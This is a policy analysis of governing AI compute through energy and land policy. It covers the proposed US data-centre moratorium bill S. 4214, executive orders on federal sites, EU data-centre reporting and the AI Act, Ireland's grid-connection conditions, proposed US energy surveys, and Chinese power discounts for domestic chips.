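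The best argument for S. 4214 is that it would give some of the richest companies in the country a strong reason to help pass an AI safety law instead of blocking one. At present, they can keep building data centers if legislators cannot agree on a law, but the bill would stop construction until legislators agreed on one. The government could also start enforcing the ban before it had any experts able to test models, because inspectors can see construction.

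There is also a good case for national action. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* that local bans push developers into nearby districts with weaker protections. It cites a project that moved across the state line after opposition in Memphis. The group's *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* makes the same argument for state action, since one new data centre can raise bills throughout a utility's region.

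### Objections and replies

*Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, an article by Turner Lee and West from the Brookings Institution think tank, argues that governments need to hold the companies accountable with or without a pause in construction. This is a fair criticism of New York's order, which will end without any new rule on AI models. Supporters of S. 4214 can answer that their pause ends only when oversight exists, but the bill leaves nearly all the design of that oversight to a later law. It names no agency to approve models, no tests, and no level of danger at which the agency should refuse approval.

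Critics from several political directions would rather regulate the technology itself. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes restrictions on technology, says a real AI safety policy would focus on evaluating models and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) argues from the left that moratoriums will not bring democratic control of AI. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge proposes stronger chip export controls, protection for whistleblowers, and a government institute with the power to evaluate frontier models.

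Purser also calls the bill's conditions a "policy grab bag". If Congress agreed on safety testing but not on union jobs, it would have to leave the ban in place or rewrite it. Purser's objection to the definition is less convincing. Ordinary cloud data centres would meet the power test, and AI made up only about a quarter of data-centre work in 2025. But a narrower test would require officials to work out what each site computes, the task energy regulators find hardest.

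Companies could also build abroad. Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022, but Purser points out that the region's growth continued, with Microsoft, Google and Amazon committing billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Some of that investment might have come even without the pause. The Gulf states are also courting data centres. The United States would lose authority over any data centre that moved abroad.

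The export ban is the sponsors' answer to this. Foreign data centres depend heavily on American-designed chips, and if replacing chips counted as upgrading, companies such as Nvidia would have almost no lawful buyers left for AI hardware. Few moratorium proposals go so far towards slowing AI everywhere, which is also why the industry and allied governments would fight it so hard. Purser warns that long export bans encourage other countries to make their own chips, and that the United States would be using up its influence on labour and environmental conditions unrelated to AI safety. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, told Long and Webb that a blanket moratorium would "hand AI over to China". China already makes AI chips, so an export ban would slow its developers without stopping them.

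A construction ban would favour companies that already have data centres. Law4Startups, a newsletter for company founders, predicts that computing power would become scarce and expensive, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft would control it. This seems right, since the bill has no provision for sharing existing capacity. Some advocates of AI safety might accept the result, because a regulator can watch a few large developers more easily than hundreds of small ones. But those developers would face less competition and have more money for lobbying, and they might come to like the ban, which would weaken the argument that a freeze gives the industry a reason to support a safety law.

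Another danger, according to one reader's reply to the LessWrong post, is that algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so developers might suddenly be able to build much more dangerous systems when construction resumed. The reader thought a pause would be worthwhile only if researchers used it for safety work, which S. 4214 does not fund.

A moratorium can also turn into a negotiation over local benefits. Hochul's order told the state's development agency to write a guide to help towns bargain with developers for child care, infrastructure, union labour and direct payments, with a formula for where to start. It is reasonable for towns to ask for these things, but once a data centre pays for a school programme, the town has a reason to keep the centre running and may resist an authority that later wants to curtail it because of a dangerous model.

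The politics could have a similar effect. The LessWrong post warns that voters will see any data-centre ban as an environmental measure, whatever its sponsors intend, and that opponents will then dismiss later proposals to regulate computing power as more environmental measures. A reader of Purser's article disagreed, arguing that the bill introduces people worried about jobs and the environment to the risks of AI while taking their own concerns seriously. Coalitions often form that way, but this one would be hardest to hold together if developers offered to cover everyone's electricity costs and protect the water supply, because many of its members would then have what they wanted without a safety law.

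## US federal land and power offered in return for security and model testing

A government can offer land, permits or power to developers who agree to conditions, whereas a moratorium also stops projects by companies that would have accepted rules on AI. In January 2025 the US government offered federal sites and help with grid connections, on terms that included security standards and access to models for testing. Six months later a new administration kept the offer of land but dropped almost all of the terms.

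### What Executive Order 14141 offered and required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. The order directed the Departments of Defense and Energy to each look for at least three sites on their own land. Developers would lease the land at market value, build and own the data centres, and aim to run them at full capacity by the end of 2027.

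The offer covered "frontier AI data centers", meaning sites that could, within a reasonable time, develop a model roughly as good as the best at the time. The definition contains no figure in megawatts or FLOP, so better chips would not have made it out of date, but officials would have had to judge which sites met it. Applicants also had to describe the frontier training they planned to do, which Texas never asked for.

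The order offered modest help with grid connections. The Secretary of Energy would require grid operators to report where existing power plants had spare connection capacity, and would list the most promising connection points and discuss upgrades with the operators. The order did not move any developer up a connection queue. It gave instructions to federal agencies, and its definition of an agency excludes independent regulators such as FERC.

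In return, the departments were to write conditions into the leases, as far as their legal powers and national security allowed. Several of these conditions involved the AI Safety Institute, a testing body within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency.

| Subject | What the developer or operator had to do | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Clean power | Obtain enough new clean generation to match the site's use hour by hour | Defense or Energy, as landlord |
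| Security | Follow cyber, physical and supply-chain standards that also protect model weights | Commerce, through NIST and the AI Safety Institute, chose the standards; the landlord put them in the lease |
| Computing hardware | Meet stricter safeguards, with penalties for breaches | Defense, by regulation; Energy was to copy the rules for its own sites |
| Model evaluation | Sign an agreement to cooperate in assessing models for national-security and other major risks | The AI Safety Institute |
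| Investors | Report sources of money and limit the role of anyone the government considered a security risk | Defense or Energy |
| Government use | Join regular assessments of models' security implications and offer the models to the government on market terms or better | No single agency named |
| American chips | Buy a share of advanced chips made in the United States, or plan to approve them for use | Defense or Energy, consulting Commerce |

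Developers also had to pay all the costs of their projects and plan to offer spare computing power to small firms.

The testing condition covered models "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site", so a company that trained a model elsewhere but served it from federal land would still have had to cooperate. But the agreement committed it only to "collaborative research and evaluations". The order set no tests or pass mark, and gave nobody the power to delay a release. The condition applied to whoever owned or operated the data centre. An AI developer renting space there might be neither, so the lease would have had to extend the duty to tenants.

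### What Executive Order 14318 kept and dropped

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 through Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order covers data centres that need more than 100 MW of new load dedicated to AI, so the 130 MW site in the Virginia example would qualify. It also covers projects that supply such data centres, including power lines, gas turbines and chip factories, if they meet one of four tests:

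- the sponsor has committed at least $500 million;
- the project adds more than 100 MW of load;
- it protects national security;
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

Unlike Québec's cryptocurrency miners, a developer benefits under the order from declaring what its computers are for. The government could therefore learn about AI projects without inspections, though the order does not use the information for AI safety.

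Most of the order's help concerns permits. Agencies are to use and create "categorical exclusions", which let types of project that normally do little environmental harm skip a full review. The order presumes that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger environmental review. The federal permitting council can publish timetables for faster decisions, and the Environmental Protection Agency is to change rules that affect these projects. Wildlife officials are to assess ten years of common construction work in a single review. The order also calls for loans, grants and tax incentives.

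The order contains no requirements on clean power, model weights, model evaluation, investors or American chips, and it supports coal and gas equipment. Its only security condition on land applies to leases on military bases and is meant to protect the base. The rule that developers cover their own costs returned later. Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* (2026) reports that major technology companies have committed to funding grid upgrades and building dedicated power sources. The government thus still wants something in return for its help, but what it now wants is protection against higher electricity bills.

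Biden's order was revoked before the Energy Department had invited any proposals, so no company leased the department's land on the order's terms. The departments were originally due to announce winners by 30 June 2025. The security and testing conditions in a signed lease could have remained in force after the revocation.

### The Energy Department's sites in late 2026

The Department of Energy chose four sites in July 2025 from the 16 it had identified that April. Its largest announced project is at a fifth site, in Portsmouth, Ohio. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) describes a plan for that site by SB Energy, part of the Japanese group SoftBank. In July 2026, the department announced developers for Paducah, in Kentucky, and Savannah River, in South Carolina. According to Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak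 Ridge*, it turned down the proposals for Oak Ridge in August, at least for now, to concentrate on completing the Portsmouth and Paducah leases.

| Site | Developer | Data centre | New power planned | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy | 10 GW | 10 GW, at least 9.2 GW from gas | Completing the lease, August 2026 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield; NextEra builds the power plants | 1.8 GW | 2 GW from gas, plus batteries | Completing the lease, August 2026; construction due to finish in 2031 |
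| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW | 2 GW on site, from gas and later nuclear | Negotiating a lease, July 2026 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | None | None | Proposals turned down for now |
| Idaho National Laboratory | None announced | Not settled | Not settled | Applications opened September 2025 |

The Department of Energy had expected to announce a selection for the Idaho site by 19 December 2025, according to Holland & Knight's *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*, but it does not appear to have done so.

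The three projects with developers total 12.8 GW. At the efficiency of the Virginia site's H100s, the 10 GW planned for Portsmouth could perform 10^26 FLOP in about nine hours, if all the chips could work on one training run. Newer chips would be faster. The lease terms are important because few landlords will have tenants with this much computing power.

Public descriptions of these projects contain little about AI security. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) covers jobs, gas plants and household bills for the Paducah project, but doesn't mention protecting model weights or testing models. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) mentions neither. Holland & Knight's summary of the Idaho offer lists "secure" infrastructure as an aim but gives no specific standards. The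 final leases could still include security or testing terms. Brookfield is an investment company and Amentum is an engineering contractor, so terms on models would also have to bind the AI companies that rent from them.

Building on federal land may also weaken state and local control. Officials are using the land partly to overcome local opposition, according to SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). The law firm Nelson Mullins (2025) expects that it could let developers build without state oversight and perhaps bypass local utility rules. Some state control remains at Paducah, where Kentucky's utility commission must approve the contract to supply the site with power. But if the federal government sets no AI requirements as landlord, a data centre on its land could face fewer conditions than one on private land nearby.

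The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* proposes that Congress restore state and local approval where these data centres use local water or power lines. It would also require public ownership, monthly reports and renewable power, and ban diesel backup generators. These terms have different aims from Biden's, although the diesel ban would also make an emergency power cut more effective.

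### Proposals to trade speed for security

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favours faster building and innovation, makes the fullest case for linking energy to AI security. Its *Special Compute Zones*, written between the two orders, proposes regions where the federal government would help companies build training clusters of at least 5 GW. The government would speed up permits and help finance new kinds of power plant. In return, companies would have to protect their hardware, networks, staff and supply chains against the most capable attackers, including Chinese state hackers. The government would help by vetting staff and testing the defences.

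IFP argues that competition leads AI companies to spend too little on security, even if all of them would prefer that everyone were secure. Training a frontier model is expensive, but a thief can run a stolen copy cheaply, and much of the harm could fall on the public. A developer that spends enough time and money to stop state hackers may fall behind rivals that don't. Faster access to energy would compensate a company for that delay and expense.

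Speed matters much more than the price of electricity. IFP puts the cost of building a data centre at about $45,000 per H100, or $11,250 a year over four years, and electricity at 5% of that yearly cost. A year of free electricity would therefore be worth about as much as 18 days' use of the equipment.

IFP criticised Biden's order for lacking a full plan for faster permits or equipment shortages, allowing only clean power, and setting security requirements that were too weak. It urged Trump to correct all three. Trump's order did much to speed up permits and allowed gas, but it removed the security requirements that IFP had wanted to strengthen.

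IFP also suggested using the Defense Production Act, which lets the President make suppliers fill chosen orders first. A developer that accepted the security terms could move ahead in the queue for turbines or transformers, which it may not be able to get just by paying more. The manufacturer GE Vernova had reportedly sold out of gas turbines beyond 2030. Priority would be a powerful incentive, because each company that moved forward would push others back. Utilities replacing worn-out transformers could be among those delayed, so the government would need to use the power sparingly.

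The Act's lending powers are a less coercive option, and IFP cites precedents for attaching conditions to public money. For example, companies that took subsidies under the CHIPS Act of 2022 had to limit certain expansion in China, and the Commerce Department could reclaim the money if they broke the terms.

*Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), from the national-security think tank CNAS, also recommends using federal sites to raise security above normal commercial standards. It asks the Department of Energy to seek ideas from industry on how to do this, a softer approach than IFP's binding commitments. FAI's *Unlocking Federal Lands for AI Compute Infrastructure* (2024) raises the same concern described earlier, that the United States will lose influence over computing that moves abroad. In Europe, CFG's *Special Compute Zones submission* proposes a regulation requiring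 EU countries to create special compute zones, with common, faster rules on energy, data centres and security.

### When a developer would accept the terms

A company will accept conditions only if the government's offer is worth more to it than the cost of complying. At the rental price used earlier, the Virginia site's 100,000 chips earn $4.8 million a day. If a federal site opened six months sooner than a private one, it would bring in about $870 million in extra revenue before running costs, which could cover a lot of security. If the developer could build its own power plant and open a private site only a month after the federal one, the federal offer would be worth about $144 million. Strict security might itself delay the federal site by a month, which would cancel that gain.

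Building on federal land has not clearly been faster so far. The Energy Department expects construction at Paducah to finish in 2031, although parts of the campus may open earlier. IFP estimates that a large gas plant can take as little as three years to build, if the developer can get turbines. Building on federal land can also trigger an environmental review that a private site might avoid, so some of Trump's permitting help only removes a disadvantage of using federal land. Anthropic proposed in July 2025 that developers be able to use federal land "when doing so aids permitting", and most companies would take the same view.

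The government is not supplying much power either. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) required Idaho applicants to pay for everything and secure their own grid agreements for new power plants. Private companies also plan to build the generation at Portsmouth and Paducah. Because the government is offering little more than land, it can't demand much in return. To get expensive security commitments, it would have to offer something scarcer, such as priority for turbines or a ready-to-use grid connection.

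However generous the offer, its security and testing conditions bind only the companies that accept it. A developer that doesn't want testing can build on private land, and one that accepts the offer can still do its riskiest work at another site, where the lease may not apply.

This gap weakens security more than testing. Testers need access to each version of a model only once, and Biden's terms would have provided it if the company ran that model anywhere on the leased site. Security, however, has to cover every copy. If a company serves users from ten data centres, it keeps the weights at all ten, and a thief can target the least secure. Strict security at a federal site would therefore protect a model best during training, before copies go elsewhere.

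### A legal duty to test models

Congress could require testing of all frontier models, regardless of where the developer gets its land and power. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to evaluate models above its FLOP threshold, including by red teaming, if the models are on the European market, even if they were trained in the United States. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. S. 4214, the moratorium bill, would halt data centre construction until AI products were required to have federal approval before release.

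A direct legal duty to test models is better than offering land and power in return for testing. It covers companies that would refuse the offer, applies to a model at every site, and does not weaken when electricity becomes plentiful. It could also cover models that need too little power to require a special site. A statute is harder to undo than an executive order. Biden's order lasted 190 days, while repealing a statute takes another vote in Congress.

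The bargain's main advantage is that a president can begin it without waiting for Congress, using land the government already owns. Signing a lease also makes it harder for a company to argue in court that the terms are unfair. But enforcement could be difficult, because few officials would evict a company from a $100 billion campus over a missed test. A lease would need smaller penalties, such as daily charges or a pause in the next phase of construction.

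The two approaches could work together. A law could require every company's models to be tested, while land and priority for equipment went to companies that agreed to security beyond the legal minimum. Until Congress passes such a law, the Energy Department could add testing and security terms to any leases it has not yet signed.

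## European reporting rules and Ireland's connection policy

The European Union's AI Act already makes developers evaluate their largest models. A separate EU energy law makes data centres report on their electricity, water and heat. Both laws require information about energy use, but they cover different companies, which report to different officials.

### What data centres report

The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 created the reporting duty, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. The duty applies to any data centre whose servers, storage and networking equipment have a combined power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Many American rules for large loads start at 75 megawatts, 150 times the European threshold.

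At the 1,180 watts per chip used earlier, a site at the 500-kilowatt reporting threshold could power about 420 H100s, which would need almost two years to perform 10^25 FLOP. Any European site that could finish such a run in a few months is therefore big enough to report, even if it draws only 3 MW, which no grid regulator would call a large load.

The first reports were due on 15 September 2024 and the second on 15 May 2025. Operators now report every May on the previous calendar year. For each site, they give its name, owner, operator and municipality, along with:

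- the power demand of the computing equipment, and the floor area;
- total energy use, with separate figures for the computing equipment and the backup generators;
- renewable energy, and how the operator obtained it;
- water use;
- waste heat reused outside the site, and its temperature;
- batteries and other services offered to the grid;
- server and storage capacity, and data traffic in and out.

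Nothing on the list identifies AI use. Server capacity comes closest, but under the regulation operators are referred to performance ratings for ordinary processors, which are a poor measure of an H100's performance. In a colocation data centre, where customers install their own servers, the operator may collect customers' figures through an anonymous internal system. The report then does not show which customer used the electricity.

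The European Commission, the EU's executive, can see every report, and each national government can see those from its own territory. Both must keep the figures for individual sites confidential. The Commission publishes totals and averages for each country and for the whole EU on an online dashboard. It can give separate averages for a type or size of data centre only if at least three sites in that group have reported.

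The early reports had large gaps, many of which the rules allowed. In the first round, an operator could leave out even its total energy use if it had a technical reason for not measuring it. Colocation operators could report server capacity for only part of their floor space. According to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European data centre trade association EUDCA, operators had to include computing equipment only if they had installed it after 6 June 2024. The guide also told operators to report even if their country had not yet put the directive into national law, but a government without such a law would have had trouble penalising those that did not. Nobody has to audit the reports, so the published totals are unverified and probably too low.

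### A public label for each site

A March 2026 draft from the European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/…* (2026), would make some of this information public through an electronic label for every reporting data centre. Other information about individual sites would stay confidential. National authorities would confirm by 15 August each year that the reports from their country were complete, and the database would warn operators about likely errors. The draft mentions auditing only as something to consider in a later review.

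The Commission published a revised draft on 2 July, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, and the proposed regulation on 21 September. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had two months to examine it. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the first labels should appear in 2027.

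The March draft based its energy grade on power usage effectiveness, called "overhead" in the formula for training computation. A site would earn an A at 1.15 or below, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026). The Virginia site, with its assumed overhead of 1.1, would get an A with either H100s or GB200s, although the GB200s do 1.6 times as much computation with the same electricity. The Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticises the draft for leaving out the efficiency of the computing equipment.

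The draft would also drop the figures on data traffic, partly because some operators had difficulty reporting them. These figures offer a weak clue to a site's purpose, because a site that uses 100 MW and sends out little data is unlikely to be streaming films. Dropping them would make the reports even less useful to an AI regulator.

The Commission is also preparing minimum performance standards. Its consultation ends on 14 December, and it aims to publish a proposal in the second quarter of 2027 (European Commission, *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*, 2026). The EU also wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Under a leaked draft, it would pursue this through a voluntary agreement (Euronews, *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments*, 2026). The EU therefore risks repeating what the US government did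 on federal land, where it helped developers build faster and asked for little in return.

### What the AI Act asks developers

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to keep technical documentation on each model's training computation, training time and energy consumption. A developer that does not know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources used.

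The Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. At the Virginia site's efficiency, that much computation uses only about 90 megawatt-hours of electricity. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers serious enough to affect the whole EU market.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training used less computation.

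These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | Energy reporting | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must provide the data | The operator of a data centre in the EU | The developer of a general-purpose model offered in the EU, wherever it was trained |
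| Threshold | 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | About 10^23 FLOP, with further duties above 10^25 |
| Energy figure | The site's use in a calendar year | The model's known or estimated use |
| Who receives it | The Commission and the host country, every year | The Commission's AI Office or a national authority, on request |
| What the public sees | National and EU totals and averages, with site labels planned for 2027 | No energy figure |

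### One training run in both sets of records

Suppose a developer splits the 10^26 FLOP run from the Virginia example between two rented data centres, one in Sweden and one in Spain. Each site draws 65 MW. The run lasts 29 days, from 15 December 2026 to 12 January 2027, and uses 45 GWh at each site.

In May 2027 the Swedish operator reports that its site has 59 MW of computing equipment and used 569 GWh in 2026, when it was busy all year. The training run used about 26 GWh of this, but the report does not separate that from the energy used for other work. The run used its remaining 19 GWh in 2027, so that figure reaches the database in May 2028, sixteen months after the run finished. The Spanish authorities receive a similar report on the site in Spain. Only the Commission can see both reports, and neither has to name the developer or the model.

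The AI Office learns of the model much sooner, because the developer must notify the Commission that the model's training will pass 10^25 FLOP. If the office requests the documentation, it learns that the training run used 10^26 FLOP, lasted 29 days and consumed an estimated 90 GWh. The Act's list of required documentation does not include the data centres' addresses.

The Commission therefore holds two site totals of 569 GWh and a model total of 90 GWh, but no information linking them. The energy reports omit the tenant, the model and the dates, and the model's documentation omits the sites. Confidentiality rules covering both sets of records would make it harder for officials to share them.

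The AI Office could use its power to request information to ask the developer where the training took place. Even then, the annual totals would reveal only gross errors, such as a claim to have used 45 GWh at a site that consumed 30 GWh all year. They could not show that a developer had understated its run, because other work uses more than 95% of each site's electricity in both years. A useful check would need daily readings for each tenant, and even those would be only indirect evidence of what the chips were doing.

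The two energy figures may not measure the same thing either. *From Chips to Grids*, from the European think tank interface, estimates that servers use 55% to 65% of a frontier AI cluster's peak power. A developer that counted only its servers might report 50 to 59 GWh for a run that took 90 GWh at the meter. The AI Act allows the Commission to set a common measurement method, which would remove this problem.

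The laws also cover different places. If a developer trains a model in Virginia and sells it in Europe, the AI Office can demand the model's documentation, but the European database has no record of the electricity used for training. If a company trains a model in Sweden for a customer outside the EU and never offers it on the European market, the site appears in the database, but the model may need no documentation.

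Adding a site number and the dates of training to the model's documentation would be enough to link the two records. The EU could start with the AI gigafactories it plans to co-fund. According to interface, there would be up to five, each with about 100,000 advanced AI processors. As a funder, the EU could require the operators to record which developer used the chips and when, without waiting for a new law.

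### Ireland's conditions for a grid connection

Ireland has gone well beyond reporting because data centres use an unusually large share of its electricity. They used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015. The Brussels Times cites an IEA forecast that their share across the EU will be just over 3% in 2030.

In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told network operators to judge data-centre applications by whether the local grid was short of capacity, whether the developer could provide its own power generation, and whether the site could cut its demand on request. The national grid operator, EirGrid, then effectively stopped offering new data-centre connections around Dublin and did not expect to resume before 2028.

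The halt did not stop data centres from using more electricity. Their share of electricity use rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, largely because sites with existing connection agreements kept adding servers. A government that wanted faster results would have to reopen those agreements, which would be much harder to defend in court than the halt.

The CRU replaced the case-by-case approach in December 2025 with standard conditions for new data centres:

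- **Generation.** A site asking for a connection of 10 megavolt-amperes or more, roughly 10 MW, must provide generation or storage to match the capacity it requests. The equipment can be on site or nearby, must be able to run on demand, and must take part in the wholesale electricity market.
- **Renewable supply.** New renewable projects in Ireland must supply at least 80% of the data centre's annual demand. The developer has six years after the site starts up to reach that level.
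- **Reporting.** The data centre must report its renewable energy use and emissions every year.

Network operators still consider whether an area has enough grid capacity, so they could refuse a connection in Dublin to a developer that meets these conditions.

Under this policy, a 130 MW site like the one in Virginia would need 130 MW of matching generation. Running at full power all year, it would use 1,139 GWh, or about 3.6% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024. The developer would have to get 911 GWh a year from new renewable projects. If Irish onshore wind farms produce 28% of their rated output on average, that would take about 370 MW of new turbines.

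The policy is a year old, and a power plant takes longer than that to plan and build, so the policy can have affected little more than applications and designs. A site that opens in 2029 would not have to meet the 80% requirement until 2035. The requirement also counts electricity over a whole year, so an Irish data centre could burn gas through a windless week and still comply. President Biden's order for federal sites, by contrast, called for clean power hour by hour.

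For AI governance, the Irish policy shows that an energy regulator can impose expensive conditions on data centres as a class when the grid's needs justify them. But the CRU does not ask which models a site will train. Its main condition could also make data centres harder to control later, because disconnection from the grid is a weaker threat to a site with its own power plant. The requirement to join the wholesale market helps a little, since it means EirGrid knows that the plant exists and when it runs.

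### The American proposal to separate training from use

The United States has no general federal requirement for data centres to report their electricity use. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, is running a voluntary pilot survey of 196 operators in Texas, Washington state, and the area around northern Virginia and the capital. After Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley asked about its plans, the agency's head said a second survey would follow and that the results would help shape a mandatory national one, but there is no binding timetable.

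Companies voluntarily publish little about their data centres' energy use. *Information Is Power*, a June 2026 paper by Maksimov from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a 2024 study of 13 major AI data-centre operators. Only Google disclosed how much electricity its AI hardware used, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported figures for their data centres separately from the rest of the company. Amazon's total could include its warehouses and grocery stores.

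Maksimov proposes that Congress fund the EIA to run a mandatory, standardised survey. Data centres would report the electricity used by computing equipment, cooling and power systems, and any on-site generation. AI data centres would also report training and inference (running a finished model for users) separately. The EIA would combine the answers and remove names before publishing them.

The reason to ask data centres about training is its effect on the grid. Training causes the sudden swings in demand described earlier, while inference is steadier and follows users' daily habits. Grid operators who do not know which to expect may hold too little power in reserve or pay for more than they need.

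The answers could also help an AI regulator. Suppose the Virginia site reported using 60% of its annual electricity, or 683 GWh, for training. On H100s at ordinary utilisation, that would be enough for about 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The regulator would not know whether this went into one huge model or thousands of experiments, but it would know which company to ask, which it could not learn from the European reports.

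Separating the electricity used for training from that used for inference would be difficult. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers to practice problems, which is technically inference, although the purpose is to train it. A developer that wanted to appear to be doing less training could count that electricity as inference unless the reporting form ruled it out. The operator of a rented building may also not know what its tenants are doing, so the duty to report would have to extend to them.

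Maksimov's second proposal concerns the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. In May 2026 NERC issued its highest level of alert about data centres and similar loads, urging grid companies to collect detailed information on them. But its standards do not bind the data centres themselves. Maksimov wants FERC and NERC to extend the standards to large loads. Their owners would then have to supply computer models of their sites' electrical behaviour, the settings of their protective equipment, and forecasts of the next day's demand. NERC would get much more timely data than an annual survey could provide, but it still would not learn which AI models the sites were running.

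### How much to keep secret

Data-centre companies regard detailed energy figures as commercially sensitive, and sometimes they are. A rival that saw a developer's electricity use for training double could guess that a large new model was coming. Details of backup power and protective equipment could help someone plan an attack. The European reports include how much spare electrical and cooling equipment each site has, which the public doesn't need to know.

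A site's total annual electricity use is much less revealing. Neighbours, planners and satellite companies can already see a 130 MW data centre, and a competitor could learn almost nothing about its algorithms from the annual figure. The public has a strong interest in that figure because other customers may have to pay for new power lines. The EU was too cautious when it made every site's figures confidential by default, and the planned labels would only partly correct this.

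Overriding the companies' objections also has a precedent. During the 1973 oil crisis, the American government depended on voluntary figures from energy companies, and many people doubted that the shortage was real. Congress responded by making reporting mandatory and, in 1976, setting up the office that became the EIA.

Removing names, as Maksimov suggests, protects companies less than it seems to. If a state has one enormous AI campus and a few small data centres, the state's total will be close to the campus's figure. Publishing the split between training and inference only for large regions, and after a year's delay, would protect most commercial plans with little harm to energy research.

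An AI regulator can do little with figures that don't name companies. It would need confidential access to the original answers, which American law could prevent. Some EIA surveys come under a statute that lets the government use the answers only for statistics, which encourages companies to be honest but rules out using the answers for enforcement. Congress would have to decide before the first survey whether an AI safety agency could see the answers, because companies that had replied under a promise of secrecy would have good reason to object if the rules changed afterwards.

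## Cheap power and chip controls: China and the Gulf

The European and American reporting rules treat all chips alike, but some local governments in China reportedly cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that use Chinese chips. The discount makes it easier for Chinese companies to do without the American chips that they can't get because of export controls. In the Gulf, available power attracts American developers who face long waits for a grid connection at home. The US government does not regulate electricity in Abu Dhabi, so its main means of control there is chip export licensing.

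### Discounts for data centres with Chinese chips

Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips in September 2025, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025). Chinese replacements need more electricity for the same work, which raised costs for companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Several companies complained to regulators. On 4 November the *Financial Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that local governments had responded with larger power subsidies. Later accounts of the subsidies' terms draw largely on that article.

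Il Sole 24 Ore names Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, which all have many data centres, as places offering the subsidy. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips* describes it as a discount on the industrial price of power. A large data centre qualifies only if all its chips are approved Chinese ones, according to TechChannel News' *China cuts data centre energy costs to rev up homegrown chip adoption*. A large site with Nvidia chips in just one hall could therefore lose its discount. Aigazine, a technology news site, says some of the incentives could cover a year's operating costs.

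These regions were already attracting data centres under a national plan. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* explains that central and western China take on more of the work that isn't needed in real time, such as offline analysis, while the east handles urgent services. Training a model suits the west because no user is waiting for an answer.

The discount is an energy rule that depends on what is inside the building, a kind of rule American regulators have avoided. An American utility would probably break the rules against undue discrimination described earlier if it charged two customers different prices for the same load because one had bought Nvidia chips. The discount is fairly easy to enforce because an inspector can read the maker's name on a chip, though not see which model the chip is training.

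The discount alone is unlikely to persuade a company to change its chips. On IFP's figures, quoted earlier, a year's electricity costs about 5% as much as a year's share of building and equipping the data centre. If Chinese chips cost the same for a given computing speed but use 2.5 times the energy, electricity rises to 12.5% of that building and equipment cost, and halving the electricity price saves about 6% of the total. The discount looks more like compensation for a switch Beijing had already ordered than an incentive to make one.

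The provinces do not appear to have published how much they have paid, or to whom. The evidence that Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips is better. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, enough to fill 11 sites the size of the Virginia example. The estimate is based partly on trade records, in which China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of the gap arises because goods travel through other countries, and the trade category includes ordinary servers. But many of the servers cost $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests AI hardware. The estimate also depends on private sources, and SemiAnalysis sells data on this market.

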